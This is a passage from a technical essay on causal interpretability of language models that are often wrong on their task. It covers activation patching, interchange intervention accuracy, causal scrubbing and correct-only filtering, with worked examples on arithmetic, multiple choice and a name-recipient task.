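# Causal Interpretability of Language Models That Perform Their Task Unreliably

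## Interventions, counterfactuals and what counts as an unreliable model

Causal interpretability research uses experiments to explain a language model's answers. Researchers change either the input text or the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, then observe the effect on the answer. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the model as a causal graph. Its nodes are computations, and its edges are *activations*, the numerical values that one computation passes to the next. If altering one node changes the answer and altering its neighbour does not, the first node probably contributes to the answer. This reasoning is simplest when the model can do the task, but many models can do it only some of the time.

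A small model might complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom locked the office, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right continuation is Anna. Suppose it names the right recipient in 7 of 10 such sentences, and a researcher suspects that one component inside the network records which person is the giver. To test this, she runs the model on a second sentence in which Anna gives the keys, copies that component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the first sentence. If she is right, the model should treat Anna as the giver and answer Tom, but it answers Anna.

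Her hypothesis may be wrong, in which case the component records something else and swapping its activation did nothing. Or the hypothesis may be right and the model made one of its ordinary errors. It names the giver instead of the recipient in 3 sentences out of 10, so if the swap made it treat Anna as the giver, its usual error would lead it to answer Anna. The answer may also have been due to chance, because the model picks its words partly at random and a second try could have produced Tom. More trials alone do not show which explanation is correct. Even if the hypothesis is exactly right, her prediction comes true only 7 times in 10 if the model errs as often after the swap as before it, which makes the hypothesis look mediocre.

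### A base run, a source run and a patched run

In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. Many papers call this an *interchange intervention*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts about landmarks.

1. In the source run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves its activations. This prompt is the *source input*.
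2. In the base run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" with nothing changed, and the researcher records the answer. This prompt is the *base input*.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with the value from the Louvre run. The model computes everything after that point from the altered value.
4. The researcher compares the patched run with the base run, for instance by looking at the scores for "Rome" and "Paris", and repeats the procedure for other activations.

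Names for the two prompts vary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the base input the "destination", and many authors call the two prompts *clean* and *corrupted*, which implies that the model is competent at the task. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) defines the clean run as the one that produces the correct answer and the corrupted run as one in which the model fails. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, likewise requires a clean prompt on which the model shows the desired behaviour. A model that answers 7 of 10 prompts correctly does not fit these definitions on the other 3, where the text is intact but the answer is wrong. "Base" and "source" imply less, since they only identify which run receives the activation and which run supplies it.

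The *task label* is the correct answer under the task's rules. The model's *own answer* is the one it gives without any intervention on its internals, whether right or wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share of unaltered prompts on which the two match. A researcher can compare the patched answer with either the task label or the own answer, and the choice matters unless the model is perfect. *Correct-only filtering* discards the prompts or prompt pairs that the unaltered model answers wrongly, so that the task label and the own answer match on all that remain.

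She also needs to measure how much the output changed. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The *logit difference* is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing answer, here Anna minus Tom. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than other measures, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally and can detect shifts too small to change the answer.

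### Changing the prompt and changing the activation

Ferrando and colleagues describe a simple experiment that estimates a token's importance by removing it from the prompt and measuring the change in the answer's probability. This shows which parts of the text matter, but not where in the network they matter. Patching can locate the information, but it still depends on changes to the prompt, because the source input is usually an edited version of the base input and the edit determines what the patch can find. In the Colosseum example, a source prompt in Italian shows where the model represents the language of the text, the Louvre prompt shows where it processes the landmark, and a pair of prompts that differ only in "city of" and "country of" shows where it selects the kind of fact to recall.

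An edited prompt normally has a task label, so a researcher can measure how often an unreliable model gets it right. A run with a transplanted activation corresponds to no prompt, so there is no correct answer to look up. The only prediction for that run comes from the hypothesis under test, which makes a surprising answer hard to assign to a cause.

### Circuits and high-level models

The hypothesis may concern parts of the network. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. To test one, they *ablate* everything outside it, meaning that they overwrite those activations with values from elsewhere, such as another prompt or an average over many prompts. Then they see how much of the behaviour survives. *Normalised faithfulness* expresses the result as a ratio:

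F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average score on the task, usually a logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 3.4, then F is 0.8. Because the formula compares averages, F can be close to 1 even when the circuit and the model give different answers on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures *error agreement*, the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly.

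Other hypotheses concern the algorithm that the network uses. Researchers express such a hypothesis as a *high-level model*, a simple algorithm written as a causal model with named variables. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of carrying in addition. For the base input 17 + 25, the algorithm sets its carry variable to 1 and outputs 42. For the source input 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a researcher forces the carry in the base calculation to 0, the algorithm outputs 32. She then patches the activations that she believes hold the carry from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If she has found the right activations, the network should also output 32. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts.

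Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals ordinary accuracy when base and source are the same input. Patching a prompt into itself changes nothing, so the network gives its own answer, and IIA is the rate at which that answer matches the algorithm's. If the algorithm always adds correctly, this rate is the task accuracy, so a network that gets 65% of additions right would score 0.65 even if nobody had tested a claim about its internals. An empty patch is still useful as a control. The experiments in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which concern models that produce a word after an instruction to avoid it, include a check that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly.

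### Four kinds of unreliability

Some errors are consistent, meaning that on certain inputs the model gives the same wrong answer every time because of how it computes the answer. Zhang and colleagues traced some wrong recipients named by GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, to specific attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that the published circuit for the task leaves out. Consistent errors complicate the choice of comparison answer and inputs, because an algorithm that always produces the task label describes the model incorrectly on those prompts. They can also corrupt the replacement activations. If the model misidentifies the giver in the source sentence, the activation that the researcher copies may carry the wrong name, so the patch inserts different information from what she intended.

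When two answers have almost the same score, an intervention on a component with no particular role in the task can change the model's answer, since even rounding can change it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model always took the most probable token. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding caused the flip. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which depends on such things as the hardware and the number of prompts in a batch.

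Near-ties mainly distort the measured effect of an intervention. Counting changed answers exaggerates small shifts near a tie and misses large shifts far from one. Probabilities also distort the effect. In a choice between two answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the favoured answer's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%, even though the logit difference changes by the same amount. Near-ties and consistent errors can overlap, since a model may lean slightly but repeatably towards the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues note that errors may concentrate where the gap between the leading answers is small.

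Sampled runs vary by design because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, whereas under *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. The z values are logits, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when it is high. With two candidates and a logit difference of 1, the stronger answer appears 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. A base run and a patched run can therefore give different answers even if the patch did nothing. *Repeat-run disagreement*, which is how often two sampled runs on the same unaltered prompt give different answers, indicates how much change to expect without any intervention. Comparisons are safer with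 confident answers, which vary less under sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that probabilities near 0 or 1 are also less sensitive to unintended variation from hardware and batching.

A model may also fail to answer in the required format. Many experiments read only the first token of the reply, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. If a reply begins "I believe the answer is A", its first token is not an answer letter. If it begins "A possible answer could be C", the scorer records A instead of C. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst scores 30.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when scored by its first token and 50.8% when scored by its written answer.

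Format failures interfere with scoring, so they put the model's own answer and its task accuracy in doubt before any patch is applied. They can also distort the measured effect of a patch, because a patch that only makes the model more likely to start with a letter raises the raw probability of every option. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the chosen letter's probability by the total for all valid letters. The correction does not cover cases where the format itself causes a wrong choice. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), models that are confidently wrong on causal questions in yes/no form are near-perfect on the same items in A/B form.

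### How often models fall short

Mueller and colleagues measured four open-weight models on tasks chosen for interpretability research. The recipient task is the one from the opening example. The synthetic multiple-choice questions contain their own answers (a box is brown; what colour is it?), the arithmetic uses numbers of up to two digits, and ARC is a set of grade-school science questions. The main figures below are accuracies under greedy decoding, with no worked examples in the prompt. The figures in brackets come from ranked-choice scoring, which treats the most probable of the listed options as the model's answer.

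| Model | Recipient | Synthetic multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC (Easy) | ARC (Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 (1.00) | 0.92 (0.92) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 (0.93) | 0.79 (0.79) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.79 (0.79) | 0.59 (0.60) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.73 (0.73) | 0.58 (0.58) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.06 (0.30) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 (0.23) | 0.03 (0.23) |

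Seventeen of the 24 accuracies under greedy decoding are below 0.9. The models are small (the largest has 8 billion parameters), but the tasks are elementary too. Gemma-2 2B gets only 0.65 on addition and 0.43 on subtraction.

The bracketed scores help separate format failures from real errors. On the recipient task, Llama-3.1 8B looks like the 7-in-10 model of the opening example, but its score rises to 1.00 when the scorer considers only the two names. In nearly all its failures, then, it ranked some other word first but still ranked the right name above the wrong one. Measuring the logit difference between the names would reveal almost no problem, while requiring the generated word to match would exclude 29% of the prompts. GPT-2 Small's score on synthetic multiple choice rises only from 0.06 to 0.30, on a test of 50 questions with four options each, where guessing would give 0.25. There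 is therefore little sign of an ability for researchers to explain. The benchmark gives no ranked-choice scores for arithmetic, so the low scores of Gemma and Qwen may include some format failures.

Mueller and colleagues write that, for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, the model should generally perform well on both the task and its counterfactuals, the altered prompts used as source inputs. They set no numerical threshold, and they kept Gemma-2 2B in their addition experiments after discarding the pairs it got wrong.

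A model that performs well on the base inputs can still fail on the counterfactual ones. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers every synthetic multiple-choice question correctly when the options are labelled A to D. When the counterfactual replaces those letters with random ones, such as E, Z, F and L, its accuracy falls to 0.52, and Gemma's falls from 1.00 to 0.70. About half of Qwen's source runs on these questions would therefore supply activations from a computation that produced a wrong answer. On ARC (Easy), the same change lowers Qwen's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.26. The recipient task mostly avoids this problem because its counterfactuals have the same form as the originals, and the models do equally well on them. The exception is the counterfactual that Mueller and colleagues use to test circuits. It replaces the giver with a third person, so the sentence has no correct answer and task accuracy is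 undefined.

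## What to compare the altered answer with

In the office-keys example, the researcher counted "Anna" as a failure because she compared the patched answer with the task label for the situation she meant to create. If she had instead compared it with one of the model's own outputs, the same patch might have counted as a success.

Comparing the altered answer with the task label tests two claims together, that the chosen activation holds the giver's name and that the rest of the network turns that name into the right recipient. A low score does not show which claim is false. Most IIA scores use this comparison, because the high-level model is usually an algorithm that solves the task perfectly, so its prediction is the label for the altered case.

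The model's own answer on the source input is a fairer target when the patch should make the base run give the same answer as the source run. The two sentences about the keys contain the same names and differ only in who gives. If the activation captures that difference, the patched answer should match the model's answer on the source sentence, even if that answer was wrong. The comparison tests whether the copied activation carries everything that made the two runs differ. It makes no sense when the prompts also differ in ways the patch doesn't affect, as they would if the source sentence were about Sarah and Ben.

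Sometimes neither run contains the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues test whether models answer multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. Suppose the right option comes fourth in the base prompt, under D, and second in a source prompt that uses other letters. Patching the position should make the model answer B, the base prompt's second letter. A researcher can write a new prompt with the base prompt's letters and the right option in second place, run the model on it without patching, and use its answer as the target. This tests whether the patched model behaves as the unpatched model does when the same combination of values occurs naturally. If the model wrongly answers A on the new prompt, then answering A after patching supports the hypothesis.

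All these comparisons reduce the output to a single answer. A stricter one uses the full output distribution, meaning the probability of every possible next token. A common measure of the gap between two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is zero only when p and q are identical. Suppose the correct answer is Anna. The unaltered model gives Anna 60% and Tom 40%, and after a patch that should change nothing under the hypothesis, it gives them 90% and 10%. The model's answer is still Anna, and the usual *loss*, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, has improved from 0.51 to 0.11. But the divergence is 0.31, so something the patch changed affects the output, contrary to the hypothesis. This comparison tests whether the intervention preserves the model's uncertainty as well as its answers,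 which matters most when many answers are near-ties.

### Copying the whole state

Suppose a model answers 70% of source inputs correctly. A researcher copies its entire final state, the activations from which it computes the scores for the next token, from the source run into the base run. Nothing from the base run can affect the answer after that, so the patched run must give the source run's answer every time. The patch therefore scores 70% when its answers are compared with the task labels for the source inputs, and 100% when they are compared with the model's own answers on those inputs.

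The 70% is just the task accuracy, and any network would reach the 100%. The model's own answer is the right target here because it stops the model's errors from counting against the patch, but matching it perfectly is not evidence of having found a particular variable.

Mueller and colleagues include a baseline that copies the source's whole activation vector at one position. On the synthetic multiple-choice questions, after they discard the cases the model gets wrong, this baseline produces the source's answer letter 100% of the time in the best layer of both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. When the hypothesis concerns the position of the answer, the baseline produces the predicted answer only 77% of the time in Gemma and 68% in Llama, because copying the whole vector can bring the source's letter along with the position. Pairs like these, in which the predicted answer differs from the source's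 answer, can distinguish a patch that moves one variable from a patch that moves everything.

### Right and wrong runs in combination

An interchange intervention depends on two unaltered runs, and an unreliable model can get either one wrong. If the model answers 80% of prompts correctly, and errors on the base and source inputs are independent, both runs are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. The table below assumes the researcher has found the right activation and her high-level model solves the task perfectly.

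| Base run | Source run | Share of pairs | What the hypothesis predicts after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% | The task label for the altered case |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | The label, if the source run computed the copied value correctly and went wrong later; otherwise the answer that follows from the wrong value |
| Wrong | Right | 16% | The label, if the base run's only error was in the value that the patch replaces; otherwise some error may remain |
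| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | Nothing definite without an account of both errors |

The second row is easy to overlook because the network answers the base input correctly. Suppose the source input is 38 + 47 and the network drops the carry, answering 75 instead of 85. The activation that should hold a carry of 1 then holds a 0. If the researcher patches it into the run on 17 + 25, the network should answer 32. Her algorithm adds 38 and 47 correctly, so it sets the carry to 1 and predicts 42. She records a failure even though the activation did what she claimed. If the network had instead answered 86 on the source input, the carry might well have been right and the error in the last digit. A wrong answer can therefore help show which intermediate value was wrong, although it is seldom conclusive.

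A right answer does not show that the intermediate value was right either, because when a question has only two possible answers, a network can hold a wrong intermediate value and still answer correctly. Correct-only filtering keeps just the first row of the table, so it removes wrong answers but not right answers that accompany wrong intermediate values.

The shares also depend on the independence assumption, which is doubtful when the source input is a light edit of the base input. If the model always gets both inputs in a pair right or both wrong, both runs are right in 80% of pairs and both wrong in 20%. If it never fails on both, both runs are right in only 60%. Researchers can count the four cases directly, without running any interventions.

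### When task accuracy limits IIA

It may seem obvious that a network cannot follow a correct algorithm more often than it gets the task right. By definition, though, task accuracy hardly limits IIA. The formula that Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, use averages over every pairing of inputs, including each input with itself. These self-pairs return the network's own answer, so they fail wherever it is wrong. With N inputs and one source per intervention there are N² pairs, N of them self-pairs, and a network with task accuracy a fails on (1 − a)N of those. This gives

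IIA ≤ 1 − (1 − a)/N

For 1,000 inputs and a task accuracy of 70%, the limit is 99.97%. Only a perfect score over all pairs requires perfect task accuracy.

A tighter limit requires assumptions about how errors arise. If a network computes a variable correctly on 90% of prompts and uses it correctly on 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel out, its task accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A patched run takes the variable from the source run, where it is right 90% of the time, and the remaining computation from the base run, where it also works 90% of the time. A completely correct hypothesis therefore scores 81%, the same as the task accuracy.

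Changing the assumptions moves the score in either direction:

- If the researcher uses only source inputs that the network answers correctly, the copied variable is always right and IIA rises to 90%, above the task accuracy on the base inputs.
- If a confusing prompt always spoils both steps together, a patched run succeeds only when both prompts are clear. With task accuracy still at 81%, IIA falls to 66%.
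- The patches may create easy cases more often than the dataset contains them. A network that gets 90% of one kind of prompt right and 50% of another has a task accuracy of 70% on an even mixture. If three quarters of the patches create the easier kind, and the patched network behaves as it would on natural prompts of that kind, IIA is 80%.

When the researcher copies the whole final state, by contrast, IIA against labels exactly equals task accuracy on the source inputs. Wu and colleagues point out that if the high-level model makes the same errors as the network, IIA can reach 100% at any level of task accuracy. For example, an algorithm that never carries when adding could perfectly describe a network that does the same.

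High task accuracy does not guarantee a high IIA. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network with 100% task accuracy that outputs "true" only when both its inputs are 1. If its first hidden unit stood for the first input, copying that unit's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should produce "true". The patched output is instead −0.26, below the threshold of 0, so the network answers "false". This happens because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden values by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that each correspond to one input, and every intervention on them succeeds. The low IIA was therefore due entirely to the choice of which hidden values to patch.

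### Alpaca and the price range

In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared task accuracy with IIA in an early attempt to find an algorithm's variables inside a language model with billions of parameters. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes if the amount fell within the range and no otherwise. The researchers used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made errors outside those widths. Alpaca was right 85% of the time on the resulting task.

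Their method, Boundless DAS, learns which part of an activation to swap. It uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activation vector such that exchanging some of the rotated dimensions between two runs yields the high-level model's prediction as often as possible. It also learns how many dimensions to exchange. The four high-level models they tried all solve the task perfectly. One checks only the lower limit as a separate step, one checks both limits, one measures the distance from the middle of the range, and one passes the range along as a single unit. Each IIA figure is the highest over all the layers and text positions tested.

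| Test | Task accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Both limits | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Distance from the middle | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Range as a unit | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Both limits, only inputs Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Both limits, only inputs Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Lower limit, new price range | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both limits, irrelevant text added | 0.84 | 0.83 |
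| Both limits, "True/False" for "yes/no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Wu and colleagues treat task accuracy as the practical ceiling on IIA. By that standard, the first two algorithms match Alpaca about as well as any could, and the other two fall well short. Random rotations give a baseline of about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others, which widens the contrast. The price-range and added-text tests support the same reading, since IIA stays close to task accuracy on prompts not used in the search.

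The correct-only result complicates the idea of a ceiling, because removing every input that Alpaca gets wrong raised the two-limit algorithm's score only from 0.86 to 0.88. If Alpaca's errors explained the gap to 1.00, removing them should have nearly closed it. Most of the gap must have some other cause, such as a patch that captures the variables imperfectly or an algorithm that is only roughly right. An IIA equal to the task accuracy can therefore be a coincidence, since the two can fall short of 1.00 for different reasons.

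Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on the inputs it gets wrong and narrowly misses the right output. They stress that the score on these inputs, 0.71, is far above the task accuracy of zero. The positions with high scores are also largely the same as in the main experiment (a correlation of 0.84). But zero is the wrong baseline for a yes/no task, because a patch that does nothing can still count as a success. This happens when Alpaca wrongly says no and the algorithm predicts that the patch should turn the correct yes into a no. If half the pairs call for a changed answer, as the 0.50 for random rotations suggests, an ineffective patch would score about 0.50 on these inputs too, and the evidence for a shared mechanism is the margin of roughly 0.2 above that.

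The lower-limit algorithm's score of 0.90 exceeds the task accuracy. Wu and colleagues explain that an intervention can occasionally put the model in a better state. Selection may also contribute, because this score is the highest across many locations and comes from the best of three training runs.

For another control, they applied the method to the first layer of an untrained network with random weights. The network got almost nothing right, yet IIA reached 69% at some positions, against 66% for always giving the most frequent answer. The search had found a direction that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and it could push the output towards "dog" and "give" equally well. IIA fell to 0% on all the robustness checks. An IIA above task accuracy may therefore reflect what the search added to the network, and testing on new prompts can reveal this.

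### Predictions that no unaltered prompt can check

For many patches, the unaltered network has no answer of its own to compare with the altered one. In the earlier carry example, the algorithm predicts 32 for 17 + 25 with the carry taken from 30 + 47. An unaltered network should answer 42 to the first sum and 77 to the second, and no other pairing of the four numbers gives 32. Other sums do equal 32, such as 12 + 20, but they have different digits. A matching sum would need a 7 and a 5 in the last column with nothing to carry, which is impossible because 7 + 5 = 12.

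Only the high-level model can supply a target here, so the researcher cannot allow for the network's ordinary errors. She can at least check the unpatched answer. A network that forgets to carry will answer 32 to the base sum even before the patch. If it still answers 32 afterward, the intervention counts as a success although the answer did not change. She can also predict the change relative to the unpatched answer. If only the carry changed, the answer should drop by ten, so a network that had answered 43 should now answer 33. This assumes that the original error has nothing to do with the carry.

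An impossible combination may also put the network in a state that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that common interventions often shift activations away from their natural distribution, and that some of these shifts activate otherwise dormant pathways. A wrong answer after such a patch could come from the unnatural state, and the researcher cannot easily tell whether it does because there is no natural run to compare it with.

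Mueller and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing some pairs carefully. In one example, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Setting the carry to 0 changes 92 to 82, which is also the correct answer to the source sum, so the network's own answer on the source can serve as the target. However, copying the entire answer from the source run would also pass this test. The other half of their dataset consists of random pairs, which guard against this. But in about half of the random pairs the answer should not change, so a patch with no effect would pass on roughly a quarter of the whole dataset.

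Their results on the carry are weak even though they discard every case with a wrong run. In the best layer, the highest score by any method is 65% for Llama-3.1 8B, which they describe as faint signs of success, and 44% for Gemma-2 2B, which they describe as chance level. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a form that their methods cannot detect. Since they had removed the visible errors, poor task accuracy cannot be the main explanation.

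### Effects on the model and effects in the world

When researchers change the text and leave the activations alone, the model can always supply its own baseline. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for methods that explain how much a concept influences a text classifier. It consists of restaurant reviews together with versions that crowdworkers rewrote so that one aspect changed, for instance from good food to bad food. The benchmark defines the concept's effect on a review as the classifier's output on the edited text minus its output on the original:

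effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

N is the vector of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible star ratings. An explanation method estimates this difference, and its error is the distance between the estimate and the measured difference.

The definition does not use human ratings because the object of study is the classifier. Suppose bad food lowers people's ratings from four stars to two, but lowers the classifier's rating only from four to three. An explanation that reports a two-star drop is right about diners but wrong about the classifier. A benchmark that used human ratings as its target would score that explanation as correct, and this error would be most common for the classifiers that agree least with people. When the target is the classifier's own output, a method can get a perfect score for explaining a bad classifier.

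Geiger and colleagues count this kind of estimate as a case of causal abstraction in which the high-level model is a chain of two variables. Because the chain has no intermediate step, it never requires an impossible combination of values, such as a carry that contradicts its digits, but it also doesn't show where in the network the effect arises. Researchers can apply the principle to claims about internal variables only where they can write a prompt with the right combination of values.

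### Causal scrubbing and the average loss

The choice between labels and the model's own behaviour has been most contentious in *causal scrubbing*, a test that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A hypothesis is a simplified graph whose nodes correspond to parts of the network. If two inputs are equivalent at a node under the hypothesis, the network should perform equally well with the activation from either. The algorithm works backwards from the output and replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen equivalent input. If a part is unimportant under the hypothesis, its replacement activation can come from any input. The algorithm then compares the average performance of this "scrubbed" network with that of the original, usually by the loss on the task labels. On Redwood Research's scale, 100% means that the scrubbed network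 has the same loss as the original, and 0% means that its loss equals the original network's loss on shuffled labels.

In principle this suits an unreliable model, because a hypothesis whose rule disagrees with the label on some inputs predicts that the network will be wrong there. In practice the average can hide a false hypothesis, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows with artificial programs whose workings are known. One program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its answers are always off by 2. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, the scrubbing algorithm replaces that number at random. In a quarter of cases the replacement cancels the mistake and the error is 0. In another quarter the error rises to 4, and in the remaining half it stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the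 false hypothesis scores 100%.

The hypothesis passes the test only because the program contains a mistake. Without the extra 2, the original error would be 0 and the scrubbed error 1, so the test would catch the problem. The post concludes that such cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly, because some answers can improve while others get worse. It recommends checking the loss on individual inputs. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original program's outputs would also work, because they differ by 2 in half the cases, regardless of the labels.

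A second example in the post is more extreme. The task is to say whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but the program just returns the first bit, which is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit leaves the average error at 0.5, which the post counts as full recovery. But shuffled labels also give 0.5, so the two ends of the scale are the same and the percentage is meaningless. When a model performs at chance, a score based on task loss has nothing to recover, even if the model follows a simple and exact rule, as this program does.

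A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* asked why one would compare the two networks' losses instead of measuring the divergence between their outputs directly. Differences in loss can be positive on one input and negative on another, so they can average to zero even when the outputs differ. A divergence is never negative, so its average is zero only when the outputs agree on every input.

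There is still a reasonable case for using the average. Redwood Research set out to explain a chosen quantity, such as why a model achieves a low loss, and a hypothesis can do that without accounting for every output. Some of an unreliable model's errors may follow no pattern that a person could state. If the target is the model's exact output distribution, a hypothesis has to reproduce those errors too, so a good explanation of the part that works may look poor. This objection is weaker for the artificial programs above, whose errors are perfectly regular, than for a real network with many near-ties.

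Even so, a score based on loss can make an explanation look better than it is. Redwood Research describe a network that uses a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress the rule where it does not apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing components only do harm. A hypothesis that leaves them out therefore makes the scrubbed network perform better than the real one, and this gain can offset the loss from something else the hypothesis has missed. Intermediate percentages are also hard to interpret. The team's first account of how a small model continues repeated text recovered 35% of the performance and a refined version recovered 86%, but one of the researchers later wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

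Mueller and colleagues use a separate measure for each aim when they evaluate circuits. They calculate normalised faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and draw a curve through the results. Their *integrated circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve, so it increases when a circuit outscores the full model. Their *integrated circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, so scoring above the full model increases it as much as scoring below it by the same amount. The distance is the better choice for explaining a model that is often wrong, because improving on the model counts as a mismatch. But both measures are calculated from normalised faithfulness, so they also miss differences that cancel out across prompts.

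## Keeping only the inputs the model answers correctly

Keeping only the inputs the model answers correctly removes the need to choose between the task label and the model's answer. In the part of their benchmark that tests high-level models, Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the language model gets the base input or any of its source inputs wrong. They mention explaining the model's failures as a possible extension.

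*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced *causal tracing*, is an influential early example of correct-only filtering. Causal tracing adds random noise to the model's representation of a subject's name, which makes the correct completion less likely. It then restores one activation at a time from a run without noise and measures how much of the lost probability returns. The study applied this method to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, "knows", meaning that under greedy decoding the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word. The restriction makes sense because there is no recall to trace when the model hasn't learned the fact. But the standard is weak, since the correct next token had an average probability of only 27.0%. At temperature 1, the model would have produced a different token about 73% of the time.

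Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of filtering in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Their method finds the inputs on which a hypothesis holds, and it starts from correctly answered inputs to separate failures of interpretation from failures at the task. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate a logical formula and measured an IIA of about 0.78 at a place in the network where the result might be stored. The network answers all the inputs that remain after filtering correctly, so a wrong answer in the base or source run cannot explain the missing 0.22. The hypothesis, or the choice of activation, must be at least partly wrong.

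Filtering costs these experiments almost nothing, because the network is right 99.7% of the time on the logic task and a second model is right more than 98% of the time on another. The inputs that remain are practically the whole task. With a less accurate model, the same step changes the quantity that the experiment estimates. If a is the task accuracy, the average effect of an intervention over all prompts is

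overall effect = a × (effect on prompts answered correctly) + (1 − a) × (effect on prompts answered wrongly)

and filtering estimates only the first effect. Suppose ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 2 on the prompts a model gets right and has no effect on the others. At 65% accuracy, the overall effect is 1.3. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who reports 2 has learned about the additions that the model can already do, which is a narrower subject than how the model adds.

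### How much data survives

If errors are independent, the share of examples kept is the accuracy squared for the usual pair of inputs and cubed for a triple. A triple adds a second source input, for example to patch two variables from different prompts. Mueller and colleagues measured the accuracies below.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Pairs kept | Triples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, addition | 0.96 | 92% | 88% |
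| Llama-3.1 8B, ARC (Challenge) | 0.79 | 62% | 49% |
| Gemma-2 2B, addition | 0.65 | 42% | 27% |
| Gemma-2 2B, subtraction | 0.43 | 18% | 8% |

Because errors within a pair are often related, the share of pairs kept at 65% accuracy could lie anywhere between 30% and 65%.

How much the loss matters depends partly on how many prompts are available. The benchmark's arithmetic dataset has about 75,000 questions, so a researcher can discard more than half of the pairs and still have plenty. Its synthetic multiple-choice dataset has only 260, so keeping 42% would leave about 110.

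If filtering changes the mixture of prompts, a larger dataset does not correct the change. Suppose half of a set of additions require a carry, and the model answers 85% of the sums without a carry correctly but 45% of those with one, for an overall accuracy of 65%. After filtering, carries appear in 35% of the base inputs instead of 50%, and pairs in which both sums carry fall from 25% of the data to 12%. An experiment on the carry variable would therefore lose many of the inputs on which that variable matters most. Researchers can show this change by reporting the composition of the data before and after filtering.

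### Correct answers that are guesses

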